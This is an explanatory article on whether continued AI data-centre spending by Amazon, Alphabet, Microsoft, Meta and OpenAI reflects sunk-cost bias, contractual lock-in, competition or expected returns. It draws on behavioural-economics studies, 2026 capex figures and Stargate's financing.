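# Sunk costs and escalation of commitment in AI investment

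## Sunk costs, binding commitments and reasons to keep spending

A sunk cost is money that has been spent and cannot be recovered. Economists generally hold that it should not affect the next decision, because the money is gone whichever option a person picks. The sunk cost fallacy is the mistake of continuing because of what one has already spent, when future costs and benefits favour stopping. Escalation of commitment is a related behaviour in which people put more into a course of action after bad news about it, often to justify their earlier decision.

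Both ideas now figure in the argument over AI investment. Training and running AI models takes a great deal of compute (processing capacity), most of it in data centres full of specialised chips. Much of the cost is capital expenditure (capex), spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and, by most counts, Meta. Critics say that these companies, and the AI developers that buy compute from them, keep building data centres and training and releasing larger models partly because they have already spent or promised so much. Defenders say the spending is based on expected demand and returns.

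You can't tell from continued spending alone whether a company is committing the sunk cost fallacy, because a company making a sound investment would also keep spending.

### Four explanations of the same behaviour

Critics attribute the continued spending to sunk-cost bias. In their view, executives who have put billions of dollars and their own reputations into a plan carry on because they find it painful to admit the waste.

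Lock-in can produce the same behaviour without any bias. It occurs when earlier contracts, debts or assets make stopping costly from now on. A committed cost is money that a company has not yet paid but owes under a contract, and can avoid only by paying a penalty, renegotiating or defaulting. Take-or-pay contracts create such costs by requiring the customer to pay for capacity even if it goes unused. Suppose an AI developer signs one for five years of compute at $1 billion a year. After the first year, $1 billion is sunk and $4 billion is committed. If the developer then comes to doubt its next model, cancelling the training run saves almost nothing on compute. It still owes the $4 billion, so training the model may be sensible even if signing the contract was unwise.

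A company may also keep spending because of competition. If it stops and its rivals do not, it may lose customers, researchers or its position among the leading companies. Because that loss would occur in the future, it is relevant to the decision whether to keep spending.

Defenders of the spending offer another explanation, which is that companies expect large future returns. A company with that expectation can run down its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) for years and still be right to spend. But its forecast may be wrong, and if enough investors share the error, the result is a bubble, a period in which asset prices far exceed what the assets' future earnings can justify. People can overestimate future returns without considering what they have already spent, so a bubble in AI would not by itself show that anyone had committed the sunk cost fallacy.

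### How good is the evidence for the bias?

Much of the evidence on escalation comes from people answering hypothetical questions. The founding experiment is Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which business students played a financial executive at a company with falling income. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get $10 million for research and development. Others read that somebody else had made the choice. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money, and had $20 million more to split between the two. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) reports that Staw had the students who made the first choice themselves write their names on each page of the case materials, to make them feel responsible for it.

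Students put the most money into the chosen division when they had picked it themselves and it had failed. In a similar experiment by Staw and Fox with 96 business students, those responsible for the earlier investment gave the weak division an average of $12.97 million, against $9.43 million from those who had inherited the investment. The earlier money was equally unrecoverable for both groups, and only responsibility for the decision differed, so the design tests self-justification more than the effect of sunk costs.

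The result has not held up especially well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, repeated the experiment with 365 people, about one and a half times Staw's sample, and found no effect of responsibility. Their participants gave more to whichever division was doing better. The replication left out a step in which Staw's responsible group wrote a short defence of the first choice, which could matter if self-justification drives the effect. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

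In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested whether past spending itself makes people keep spending. They asked college students to imagine running an airline company that had invested $10 million in a plane invisible to conventional radar. When the project is 90% complete, another firm begins selling a radar-proof plane that is faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the remaining 10%. A second group read a version with no past spending, in which an employee suggests using the last $1 million of research funds to develop such a plane, with the same superior competitor already on the market. Only 10 of 60 said yes. Because a $1 million plane might have sounded shoddy, Arkes and Blumer tried a third version in which the new plane would cost $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes.

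The gap is large, but only the first group was offered a $10 million plane for about $1 million more. A student could have thought that offer worth taking, but not the other two, without considering the money already spent.

A field experiment in the same paper avoids the problem. Arkes and Blumer gave random discounts to people buying season tickets at a university theatre, so some paid $15, some $13 and some $8 for the same tickets. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 for the two discount groups. In the second half of the season, the groups no longer differed significantly. The sample was small (54 people), but later work in which people invested real effort also found a sunk cost effect. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery, then offered to swap it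 for a better one. About 23% refused, and the ordinary tendency to overvalue what one owns explained only about a third of the effect.

To explain why people keep spending because of what they have already spent, Arkes and Blumer point to the wish not to appear wasteful and to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. In prospect theory, each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Someone who has already lost a lot barely feels another small loss but feels real relief at a gain of the same size, and so accepts gambles that someone starting from zero would refuse.

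When Arkes and Blumer asked students to rate the plane's chance of financial success, those with money already in the project averaged 41 out of 100 and those without averaged 34. They could not tell whether the higher estimate caused the decision to continue or followed from it. Either way, past spending may inflate the forecast itself, so an executive could sincerely present a forward-looking case for more data centres and still be biased.

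Students spending imaginary money face very different decisions from chief executives, but real companies are hard to study because a firm that pays more for something usually expected more from it. Guenzel (2025), in *In Too Deep*, found a setting where the price changes by chance. In some American mergers, the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares, so the dollar cost rises and falls with the buyer's share price between signing and closing. Guenzel isolated the part of that change that came from the stock market as a whole, compared acquisitions from the same year, and looked at whether the buyer later sold the business.

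Buyers kept their acquisitions longer when market swings had raised the cost. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the cost change lowered the rate of resale by 8 to 9%. Market swings after a deal closed did not predict resale, and neither did swings during deals with a fixed dollar price, as one would expect if the extra cost itself was responsible. The effect shrank by 30 to 50% once the chief executive who made the acquisition had left.

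This is by far the strongest evidence that sunk costs sway real companies. But the effect is modest and applies to decisions that were probably close anyway, so explaining an entire building boom would take much more. It is also unclear how the finding applies to the hyperscalers, because Guenzel found more of the bias in firms without financial constraints but less in larger firms, and the hyperscalers fit both descriptions.

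In *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, Gwern Branwen accepts that large organisations persist with bad projects but thinks the convincing examples probably have non-psychological causes, such as competition. One example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding after the commercial case had collapsed. Legal and political ties made withdrawal very hard, and the politicians and officials involved had their own interests in continuing and did not bear the nation's losses themselves. Branwen adds that switching projects costs money, and that past investment can indicate how much work remains.

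Guenzel's design partly addresses this, because pressure from rivals does not depend on how the stock market moved between signing and closing, so competition cannot easily explain the result. Nobody has similar random variation to study for AI data centres, though, and there Branwen seems right that anyone alleging bias has to show that contracts, rivals and forecasts do not already explain the spending.

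### A half-built data centre

Suppose a firm has spent $6 billion on a data centre that needs $4 billion more. The data centre will be worth $5 billion if finished but would sell for only $0.5 billion as it stands. Finishing yields $1 billion from here ($5 billion less $4 billion), which is more than the firm would get by selling now, so it should finish. The project as a whole still loses $5 billion, and the firm should never have started it, but that does not mean it should stop now.

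Now suppose demand weakens, so that the finished building will be worth only $4.2 billion. Finishing now yields $0.2 billion and selling yields $0.5 billion, so the firm should sell. But if its contracts impose a $1 billion penalty for cancelling, selling loses $0.5 billion, and an unbiased firm would again choose to finish.

The general rule is to continue if

*V* − *C* > *S* − *P*,

where *V* is the value when finished, *C* the remaining cost, *S* the sale price today and *P* the penalty for cancelling. The $6 billion appears nowhere. Without a penalty, this firm should finish only if the completed data centre will be worth more than $4.5 billion. The penalty lowers that threshold to $3.5 billion. Between the two figures lock-in explains a decision to finish. Above $4.5 billion expected returns are enough.

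If the value is below $3.5 billion, there must be another explanation for finishing, but it need not be bias. At a value of $3.3 billion, finishing costs the firm a net $0.7 billion and cancelling costs $0.5 billion. But if cancelling would also hand a rival customers worth $0.4 billion, the cost of cancelling rises to $0.9 billion and finishing is again cheaper. To an outsider who did not know about those customers, finishing would look like the sunk cost fallacy.

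The rule also casts doubt on one of Arkes and Blumer's examples. They quote a nuclear industry executive who planned to get plants under construction before opponents could organise, after which "no one in their right mind will stop us". Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational. But construction lowers the remaining cost of a plant, which strengthens the case for finishing it even for an unbiased regulator, so a company can deliberately create lock-in by starting to build early.

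The argument that a company may as well finish what it has started does not apply to new sites or new training runs. A second data centre on the original terms would cost the full $10 billion, because none of it has been built yet, and would be worth $5 billion. The company would need expected returns, competition or an existing contract to justify the money.

### The dollar auction

Each competitor's spending also changes what its rivals must spend to keep up. The economist Martin Shubik described an extreme version of this in 1971, in which an auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay and gets nothing.

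Suppose Ann has bid 95 cents and Ben bids $1. If Ann stops, she loses 95 cents. If she bids $1.05 and Ben stops, she loses only 5 cents. Raising adds 10 cents to what she owes and gives her a chance at a dollar, so it is worth it if she thinks Ben has a better than one in ten chance of stopping. Ben then faces the same calculation. Together they now owe $2.05 for a single dollar, and the rules set no limit on the bidding.

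Ann is not committing the sunk cost fallacy, because she ignores the 95 cents she owes whatever she does. Ignoring that money is why the next bid looks cheap to her. Her mistake was entering without thinking through how Ben would reason. Real bidders may well commit the fallacy in addition to making Ann's mistake. Białek and colleagues cite penny auctions, in which losing bidders also pay, as a setting outside the laboratory where researchers have observed it.

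An AI race resembles this in some respects. A developer pays for a training run whether or not the resulting model leads the field, and a rival's better model can quickly reduce that model's value. Each new round of spending can seem worthwhile compared with falling behind, even as the combined spending exceeds the value of winning.

The comparison fails in other respects. Shubik's auction has one dollar and one winner, whereas several AI companies can profit at once by serving different customers in a growing market. The losing bidder also gets nothing, while a company that drops out of the race keeps its data centres and chips, which it can use for other work, rent out or sell, though perhaps for much less than it paid. In the terms of the rule above, those assets raise *S* and so reduce the loss from quitting. How well the auction describes AI therefore depends largely on how much of the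 prize goes to the leader. Someone who expects nearly all of it to go to the first company that reaches some level of capability will find the auction a close fit.

### Three tests

An announced total may combine money already spent, money owed under contract and plans that the company could drop without paying anything. Money already spent is irrelevant to whether the company should continue, and contracts explain further spending only up to the cost of getting out of them. Sunk-cost bias, if there is any, will be easiest to see in the spending that the company is free to cancel.

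A company that spends because it expects returns should cut back when forecasts of demand fall. If it instead spends more after bad news, and offers a new justification each time the last one fails, it looks more like the students in Staw's experiment. Outside forecasts are the better guide because people with money in a project tend to rate its chances higher.

One test for sunk-cost bias is to ask whether a newcomer with the same assets and contracts, but no past decisions to defend, would make the same choice. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes a version in which one pretends to have been "magically teleported" into the present situation. The newcomer must inherit the contracts as well as the buildings, or lock-in will look like bias. A company sometimes runs this test in practice when it changes its chief executive. The results need careful interpretation, because the effect that Guenzel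 measured shrank after such changes but didn't disappear, and a board that wants a new strategy may hire a new chief executive to get one.

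## The cloud companies' spending and the debate over an AI bubble

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta had capital expenditures of just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally of their results (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026, up from the about $640 billion they planned in January. They spent $450 billion in 2025, according to the news outlet Semafor.

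| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | 2026 capex plan, January | 2026 capex plan, October | Free cash flow | Cloud revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | $200bn | $220bn | −$42.4bn over 12 months | AWS 39% |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | −$9.1bn in the quarter | Google Cloud 103% |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | $140bn or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170bn | Positive in the quarter | Azure 48% |
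| Meta | $34.9bn | $115–135bn | $135–145bn | −$2.1bn in the quarter | – |

Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon includes finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. Excluding these leases, Amazon spent $75.9 billion, and the total for the four companies drops to about $207 billion.

Amazon and Alphabet are spending more cash than their operations bring in. Amazon (2026) reported that its operations generated $168.3 billion over the twelve months to September, 29% more than in the year before, but it spent so much on property and equipment that free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Alphabet's shortfall widened from $5.9 billion in the second quarter to $9.1 billion in the third (Gerut, 2026). The four companies' combined free cash flow over the latest twelve months was $62.4 billion, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier.

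Their cloud businesses, which rent out computing, are growing fast. Revenue at Amazon Web Services (AWS) reached $46.0 billion in the quarter, growing at its fastest rate in nearly five years. Google Cloud doubled its revenue to $30.7 billion and tripled its operating income to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) describes sales of complete systems built around Google's own AI chips, known as TPUs, as a meaningful contributor to that growth. A hardware sale brings in revenue only once, so Google Cloud's 103% growth probably overstates how fast its rental business is growing.

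Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and has no comparable cloud business to generate revenue from its spending. Meta (2026) reported that revenue rose 26% for the quarter, but costs rose 68% and operating income fell 37%.

### The case for escalation

Liz Hoffman, Semafor's business and finance editor, states the critics' case in the title of an October column, *Hyperscalers won’t stop spending until shareholders make them* (2026). Two weeks later, in *The AI boom doesn’t answer to the Fed* (2026), she added that the AI giants keep borrowing even as interest rates rise. Higher rates make future revenue worth less today, which normally rules out some projects. A company that keeps borrowing anyway either expects returns far above its borrowing costs or gives those costs little attention.

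Hoffman looks to shareholders because they now fund more of the spending directly. After buying back an average of $14 billion of its stock per quarter for five years, Alphabet bought none in the first quarter of 2026. In June it raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, its first such sale since 2005. Investors can sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones, but they cannot outvote Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the votes at Meta.

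Hoffman may well be right about who could stop the spending, but that doesn't explain why executives continue. An executive who was escalating commitment would keep spending until shareholders intervened, and so would one who enjoyed running a bigger company, or one who had good reason to expect high returns.

The economist Servaas Storm disputes the expected returns in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (2025), arguing that making models larger brings diminishing improvements and that customers will not pay enough to cover the cost of the data centres. The evidence so far goes against the doubts about demand. Amazon reported that large American companies were spending nearly seven times as much on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, as a year earlier. Even if Storm is right about scaling, that would suggest a bad forecast by the cloud companies, not escalation of commitment.

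In *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* (2024), David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, explains the spending as a result of rivalry. When Microsoft raises its spending, Amazon has a reason to raise its own, and Microsoft then has to respond. Each can easily afford the next step. Land, power and labour are scarce, so a company that waits may lose them to a rival. This resembles the dollar auction, except that the companies that lose still keep their data centres.

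Most of Cahn's account doesn't depend on bias. But Cahn also suggests that companies grow more confident as they commit more, which bias could help explain. Arkes and Blumer's students rated a project more likely to succeed when they already had money in it. If company leaders do the same, rivalry might start the spending and inflated forecasts might help keep it going.

### The risk of underinvesting

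Executives talk mostly about the risk of investing too little. On Alphabet's earnings call of 23 July 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". In a podcast interview in September 2025, Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that holding back was the greater risk. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts on 29 October 2026 that the company had to invest to keep its lead, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on the call.

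All three remarks cite future losses rather than money already spent. This is only weak evidence against sunk-cost bias, since hardly any chief executive would tell investors that a project must continue because it has already cost so much.

The argument also gets weaker as the sums grow. Pichai argued that overinvestment was the smaller risk because Alphabet could put spare infrastructure to other uses over a long life. In terms of the earlier rule, the sale price *S* was high because Alphabet itself would be the buyer. At the time, the company was spending about $13 billion a quarter from its own cash. It now spends four times as much and has sold shares to help fund it. About 65% of its technical spending goes on servers and networking equipment that it expects to last six years. Search and YouTube could have absorbed a modest surplus of chips in 2024, but it is much less clear that they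 could absorb a surplus from spending $200 billion a year.

### Why a bubble would not prove escalation

Calling AI a bubble is a claim about prices, whereas escalation concerns the reasons for companies' decisions, so either can occur without the other. Bad forecasts alone can cause a bubble, and a company may escalate while its share price is reasonable if investors have already marked the shares down for the waste.

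A bubble can give even an unbiased company a reason to build. If Alphabet's shares were overpriced in June, selling $84.8 billion of them benefited its existing shareholders at the buyers' expense. Data centres that looked too expensive to fund from Alphabet's own cash might have been worth building with money raised so cheaply.

Some sceptics make only the claim about prices. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, warns that the cloud companies could end up like airlines, with high costs, fierce competition and thin margins. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) criticises investors for their "lavish expectations about future earnings".

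### The revenue gap

Cahn set out the best-known version of the bubble argument in *AI's $600B Question* (2024). Cahn started with a year of chip sales by Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. He doubled that figure to cover the rest of the data centre's cost, then doubled it again so that companies selling AI to final customers could keep a 50% gross margin. By this calculation, AI needed to bring in about $600 billion of revenue to pay for one year's chips, far more than it was then earning.

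A similar calculation for the four companies' capex needs only the second doubling, because capex already includes buildings and power. To justify the $450 billion they spent in 2025, they would need $900 billion of revenue over the life of the assets, or $150 billion a year for six years. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the combined annualized revenue of AWS and Google Cloud grew by about $114 billion, not counting any growth at Azure or in Meta's advertising. On this measure, the 2025 spending looks roughly on course to pay for itself.

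But if the assets last only three years, the companies need $300 billion a year, and they are well short. The 2026 spending increases the amount needed to about $240 billion a year over six years, or $490 billion a year over three. These figures are crude because some of the capital spending went on warehouses, buildings last longer than chips, and part of the cloud growth had nothing to do with AI. Even so, they show how much of the disagreement depends on how long the equipment lasts.

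A second difficulty is that one company's AI revenue is often another's AI spending. Amazon's list of new AWS agreements includes Meta and OpenAI. If a developer pays its cloud bill with investors' money, the gap may have closed for the cloud company but not for its customer.

### How long does a chip last?

Companies do not deduct the whole price of a chip from profit in the year they buy it. They spread the cost over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call depreciation. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips that will be worth nothing at the end:

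- Over six years, the annual cost is $100 billion ÷ 6, or about $16.7 billion.
- Over three years, it is $100 billion ÷ 3, or about $33.3 billion.

Halving the life therefore reduces each year's profit by another $16.7 billion for the first three years. If all of Alphabet's third-quarter capex had gone on technical infrastructure, about $33 billion of it would have been for servers and networking equipment. A year of buying at that pace would add about $22 billion to annual costs if the equipment's life were three years instead of six. Google Cloud's operating income is about $44 billion a year at its current rate, although Alphabet's other businesses use many of the same machines.

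Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that the large cloud companies were overstating their profits by assuming that their chips last longer than the two to three years he estimated. The companies disagree on how long the equipment lasts. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years.

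An old chip may work for years and still not be worth running if a newer one does the same job with much less electricity. While compute is scarce, customers will rent almost any chip, so older ones keep bringing in revenue. In a glut, customers would drop the older chips first. The assumption that chips stay useful for six years is therefore partly a forecast of demand.

The accounting doesn't change the cash a company has already spent on chips, but how long a chip will earn money matters a great deal for the next order. A chip that earns money for three years instead of six has a much lower *V*, so an order that made sense assuming six years may not make sense assuming three.

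### The reply from earnings and demand

Defenders of the spending point to the cloud businesses' existing profits. AWS earned $17.8 billion in operating income in the third quarter, up from $11.4 billion a year earlier. Its operating margin was about 39%, and Google Cloud's was 36%. Both margins look somewhat better than they will later, because companies start depreciating equipment only when they put it to use, and much of what they bought in 2026 is not yet in use.

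Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts on 28 October 2026, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Jassy said a day later that customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it: "Customers are gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Both were describing their own companies' products, but *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) also finds that supplies of AI chips and memory are tight and that firms further up the supply chain are investing more in response.

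The shortage is good evidence of demand for the data centres companies are building. It is weaker evidence that the investment will be profitable, since customers can want more compute at today's price even if that price doesn't cover the full cost of supplying it. A shortage in October 2026 also doesn't guarantee one in 2028, when far more capacity will be running.

Investors' reactions were mixed. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October, erasing about $500 billion of market value, and Amazon's fell about 7% after it reported that evening. Microsoft's had risen about 4% after its results the day before, which suggests that investors had not simply turned against AI spending. Alphabet's search revenue had grown only 12%, down from 17% in the previous quarter, and one portfolio manager wrote that Google Cloud had done its job and "the problem is everything else".

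### How much investment could be justified?

One attempt to answer this from first principles is GATE, an economic model from the research institute Epoch AI, which Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues describe in *GATE: An Integrated Assessment Model for AI Automation* (2025). It links investment, AI progress and economic output in a loop:

1. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better hardware and software. Together these determine "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently software uses it.
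2. As developers train models with more effective compute, AI becomes able to do a larger share of the tasks in the economy.
3. Automating those tasks raises output. The gain is limited by the tasks that still need people, because the different kinds of work depend on one another.
4. Society consumes some of the extra output and invests the rest, partly in more compute.

The model then finds the path of investment that gives people the most valuable consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. Investment in compute should rise until another dollar spent on it brings no more benefit than a dollar spent elsewhere. Under the model's standard assumptions, the justified investment is many times what companies were spending when the model came out.

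The reason is the size of the potential gain. Workers worldwide earn more than $50 trillion a year. If an extra $1 trillion of compute let AI do a tenth of that work a year sooner, the gain would be around $5 trillion.

The result depends heavily on the second step. GATE assumes that enough effective compute will eventually automate nearly everything, and users have to choose how much is enough. Someone who chooses a much higher amount, or who shares Storm's view that more compute will not lead to such automation, will find much less investment justified. The result also depends on how easily AI can replace people in the remaining tasks and how quickly the economy can adjust.

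GATE also counts benefits to everyone, whereas a company cares about the part it can charge for. If competition pushed the price of AI close to its cost, society could gain trillions while the companies that built the data centres lost money. The model therefore can't show that Amazon's $220 billion is a good investment for Amazon. But past spending matters in the model only through the chips and knowledge it leaves behind, so a person can use the model to support enormous further spending without giving any weight to what companies have already spent.

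### Applying the three tests

Much of the future spending is already under contract. At the end of September Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, mostly leases that had not yet begun. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, notes that they stretch past 2031. The total is more than five times Alphabet's planned capex for 2026, although it includes energy and stock for resale as well as data centres. How far it locks Alphabet in depends on the cost of cancelling. The contracts may explain much of what the company spends in 2027, but its decision to sign them needs a separate explanation.

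The most revealing part of the companies' spending is the roughly $80 to $100 billion they chose to add to their combined 2026 plans between January and October. Higher chip and memory prices may account for some of the increase, but cloud growth was also speeding up. At AWS, it rose from 37% in the second quarter to 39% in the third. A forward-looking company would spend more after good news about demand.

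Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because other firms were late in delivering capacity it wanted, so the cut doesn't show whether Microsoft is willing to stop. There is better evidence of restraint from 2025, when Microsoft pulled back from early-stage projects, including one in Ohio. The investment newsletter Altimetry says the company was trimming its plans after two years of very rapid expansion, in which it took on about $175 billion of lease obligations. Altimetry recommends shares, so it is not a strong source for Microsoft's motives. But a company escalating its commitment would have found those projects hard to abandon, and Microsoft dropped them while its overall spending continued to grow.

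None of the four companies offers a clean newcomer test. Pichai, Jassy and Zuckerberg were all in charge when the boom began, so no successor has been able to review their plans afresh. The closest substitute is to look at firms with fewer existing data centres to justify. Klein observes that the AI labs are becoming hyperscalers themselves, which suggests that expected returns or competition can be reason enough to build. But the labs also have commitments and reputations at stake, so they are not true newcomers.

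Meta fits the pattern of escalation better than the other three. It raised the bottom of its spending range by $5 billion even though its operating margin had halved from 40% to 20% in a year. It told investors that Muse, its new family of AI models, is very expensive to run but should become more than ten times cheaper within a year and turn profitable as revenue grows. Advertising is still growing quickly, and Meta says AI has helped, so the company can justify the spending by its expected returns, though that case rests largely on its own forecast. If the savings don't arrive in 2027 and Meta responds by raising its budget again and giving a new reason, the charge of escalation will be much harder to dismiss.

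## Stargate and the promises that could be withdrawn

The large cloud companies pay for most of their data centres out of the profits of established businesses. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has no such profits. Its data centre programme, Stargate, depends on OpenAI's promises to pay for capacity later, which other companies borrow against. Whether OpenAI is locked in depends on what it would cost to break those promises.

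### From $500 billion to $1.4 trillion

On 21 January 2025, at the White House, OpenAI and three partners announced that they would invest $500 billion in American AI data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, was responsible for financing, and OpenAI was responsible for operations. The other two initial investors were Oracle, a database and cloud company, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. The $500 billion was a target, and the partners had not yet raised it.

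In practice Stargate became a name for data centres that other companies build and OpenAI rents. The first was in Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe was already building for Oracle. In July 2025 OpenAI agreed to rent a further 4.5 gigawatts of capacity from Oracle, in a deal worth about $300 billion over five years. In September the partners announced five more sites: two in Texas, one in New Mexico, one in Ohio and one elsewhere in the Midwest.

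OpenAI also signed large contracts with Microsoft and Amazon. On 6 November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year on average. OpenAI's annualized revenue was then on track to reach a little over $20 billion.

Several totals have followed, and they measure different things.

| Date | Sum | What it counts | Status |
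|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500bn | Stargate investment over four years | Announced |
| November 2025 | About $1.4tn | OpenAI's commitments over eight years | Contracts and plans together |
| February 2026 | About $600bn | OpenAI's compute target to 2030 | Plan |
| July 2026 | About $856bn | OpenAI's compute and infrastructure, 2026–2030 | Plan |
| November 2026 | $730.4bn | OpenAI's signed compute contracts | Owed, mostly on undisclosed terms |

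The $600 billion figure covers fewer years than the earlier $1.4 trillion one, so the drop may not be a large retreat. The later figure of $856 billion comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared for a computing deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that this July figure includes infrastructure and February's $600 billion may not, so part of the increase could come from a change of definition.

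OpenAI has spent only a small part of these sums. It expected about $36 billion of revenue in 2026 and now expects to burn $45 billion of cash, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That implies total spending of about $80 billion this year, including salaries.

The figure for signed contracts comes from AIStockWire's tracker, *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Oracle accounts for about $300 billion of the total and Microsoft for $250 billion. The tracker counts contracts at face value, including some maximum amounts that OpenAI may never have to pay. No public document gives the cancellation terms for $688 billion of the total. OpenAI owes nearly all of that money if the contracts are take-or-pay, but much of it is closer to planned spending if OpenAI can cancel cheaply.

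### Abilene and Project Jupiter

In March 2026 Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the Abilene campus from 1.2 to about 2 gigawatts. According to press reports, financing had prolonged the talks, OpenAI kept changing its forecasts of its needs, and the company preferred to put newer Nvidia chips at other sites. Oracle disputed the reports. An OpenAI executive said the company had considered the expansion and chosen to put the capacity elsewhere.

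If so, OpenAI moved the spending. In August it agreed to take up to roughly 8 gigawatts at a site in Pike County, Ohio, several times what it had given up in Texas. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reports that the first 800 megawatts are due in 2028. Abilene is evidence that OpenAI isn't attached to a particular site, even its flagship. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's attachment to the programme as a whole. The expansion was also easy to abandon because most of the money was still unspent.

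The second apparent retreat came in September 2026, when Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the developer of Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus intended for OpenAI, citing possible delays in getting power. A force majeure clause excuses or postpones a party's obligations when events beyond its control interfere. Companies often use these clauses to escape contracts, but a person familiar with the deal said Oracle cannot end this lease under any circumstances, Reuters reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026).

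The notice instead lets Oracle pay a lower rent for longer if the campus opens late. Blue Owl, the asset manager behind the developer, has about $3 billion of its own money in the project. It earns 9% a year on that money during development and expects about 11% after completion. On those figures, a year's delay postpones roughly $60 million of Blue Owl's income (11% of $3 billion less 9% of $3 billion), and Blue Owl still gets the higher rent for the full period afterwards.

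Oracle also has to cover the project's debt costs. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) puts the loan at $18 billion, and interest at even 6% would exceed $1 billion a year. The notice therefore saves Oracle very little compared with what it owes. Oracle said that Jupiter was still on schedule, and Blue Owl said that the financial commitments hadn't changed. All this shows how completely Oracle is locked in, but it isn't evidence for or against escalation, because Oracle had no option to stop.

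### Following a dollar

The money for a site like Jupiter passes through several companies:

1. OpenAI promises Oracle a dollar of future rent. It pays most of that only once the capacity is running.
2. Oracle relies on the promise to borrow money for chips and to sign a long lease on a building.
3. The developer uses Oracle's lease to get a loan for construction. At Jupiter, an $18 billion loan beside $3 billion of equity means that lenders supplied about 86 cents of each dollar.
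4. Oracle buys the chips, largely from Nvidia.
5. Nvidia invests some of its profits in OpenAI, which can use the money to pay rent to Oracle.

Critics call this circular financing. They worry that a supplier can fund part of its own sales, making orders look like more customer demand than there is. Because Nvidia sells chips for far more than they cost to make, the arrangement resembles a discount given in exchange for OpenAI shares.

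Nvidia signed a letter of intent in 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) describes how that became a $30 billion stake. Even if OpenAI passed all of that money to Oracle, it would cover only a tenth of the contract between them. The rest has to come from OpenAI's customers or other investors, so circular financing can't sustain the spending by itself.

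Nvidia's support for the Ohio site may matter more. It has agreed to guarantee as much as $105 billion for the first phase. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) ties the guarantee to an initial 4.25 gigawatts. A guarantee requires no cash upfront, but it makes lenders willing to fund a tenant they might otherwise refuse. It also concentrates the risk, because if OpenAI failed, Nvidia could lose a large customer, the value of its shares and the money it had guaranteed at once.

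### Who can leave, and who holds the debt

Nvidia dropped most of its original promise at little cost, because a letter of intent usually isn't binding. OpenAI's position is harder to judge. A source told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which is less than half of what it has promised Oracle alone. A supplier can't collect more than its customer has, so the effective penalty for cancelling may be far below the face value of the contracts. Oracle might well accept a smaller or slower contract rather than push its biggest customer into bankruptcy. But OpenAI's shareholders could lose the company if it defaulted.

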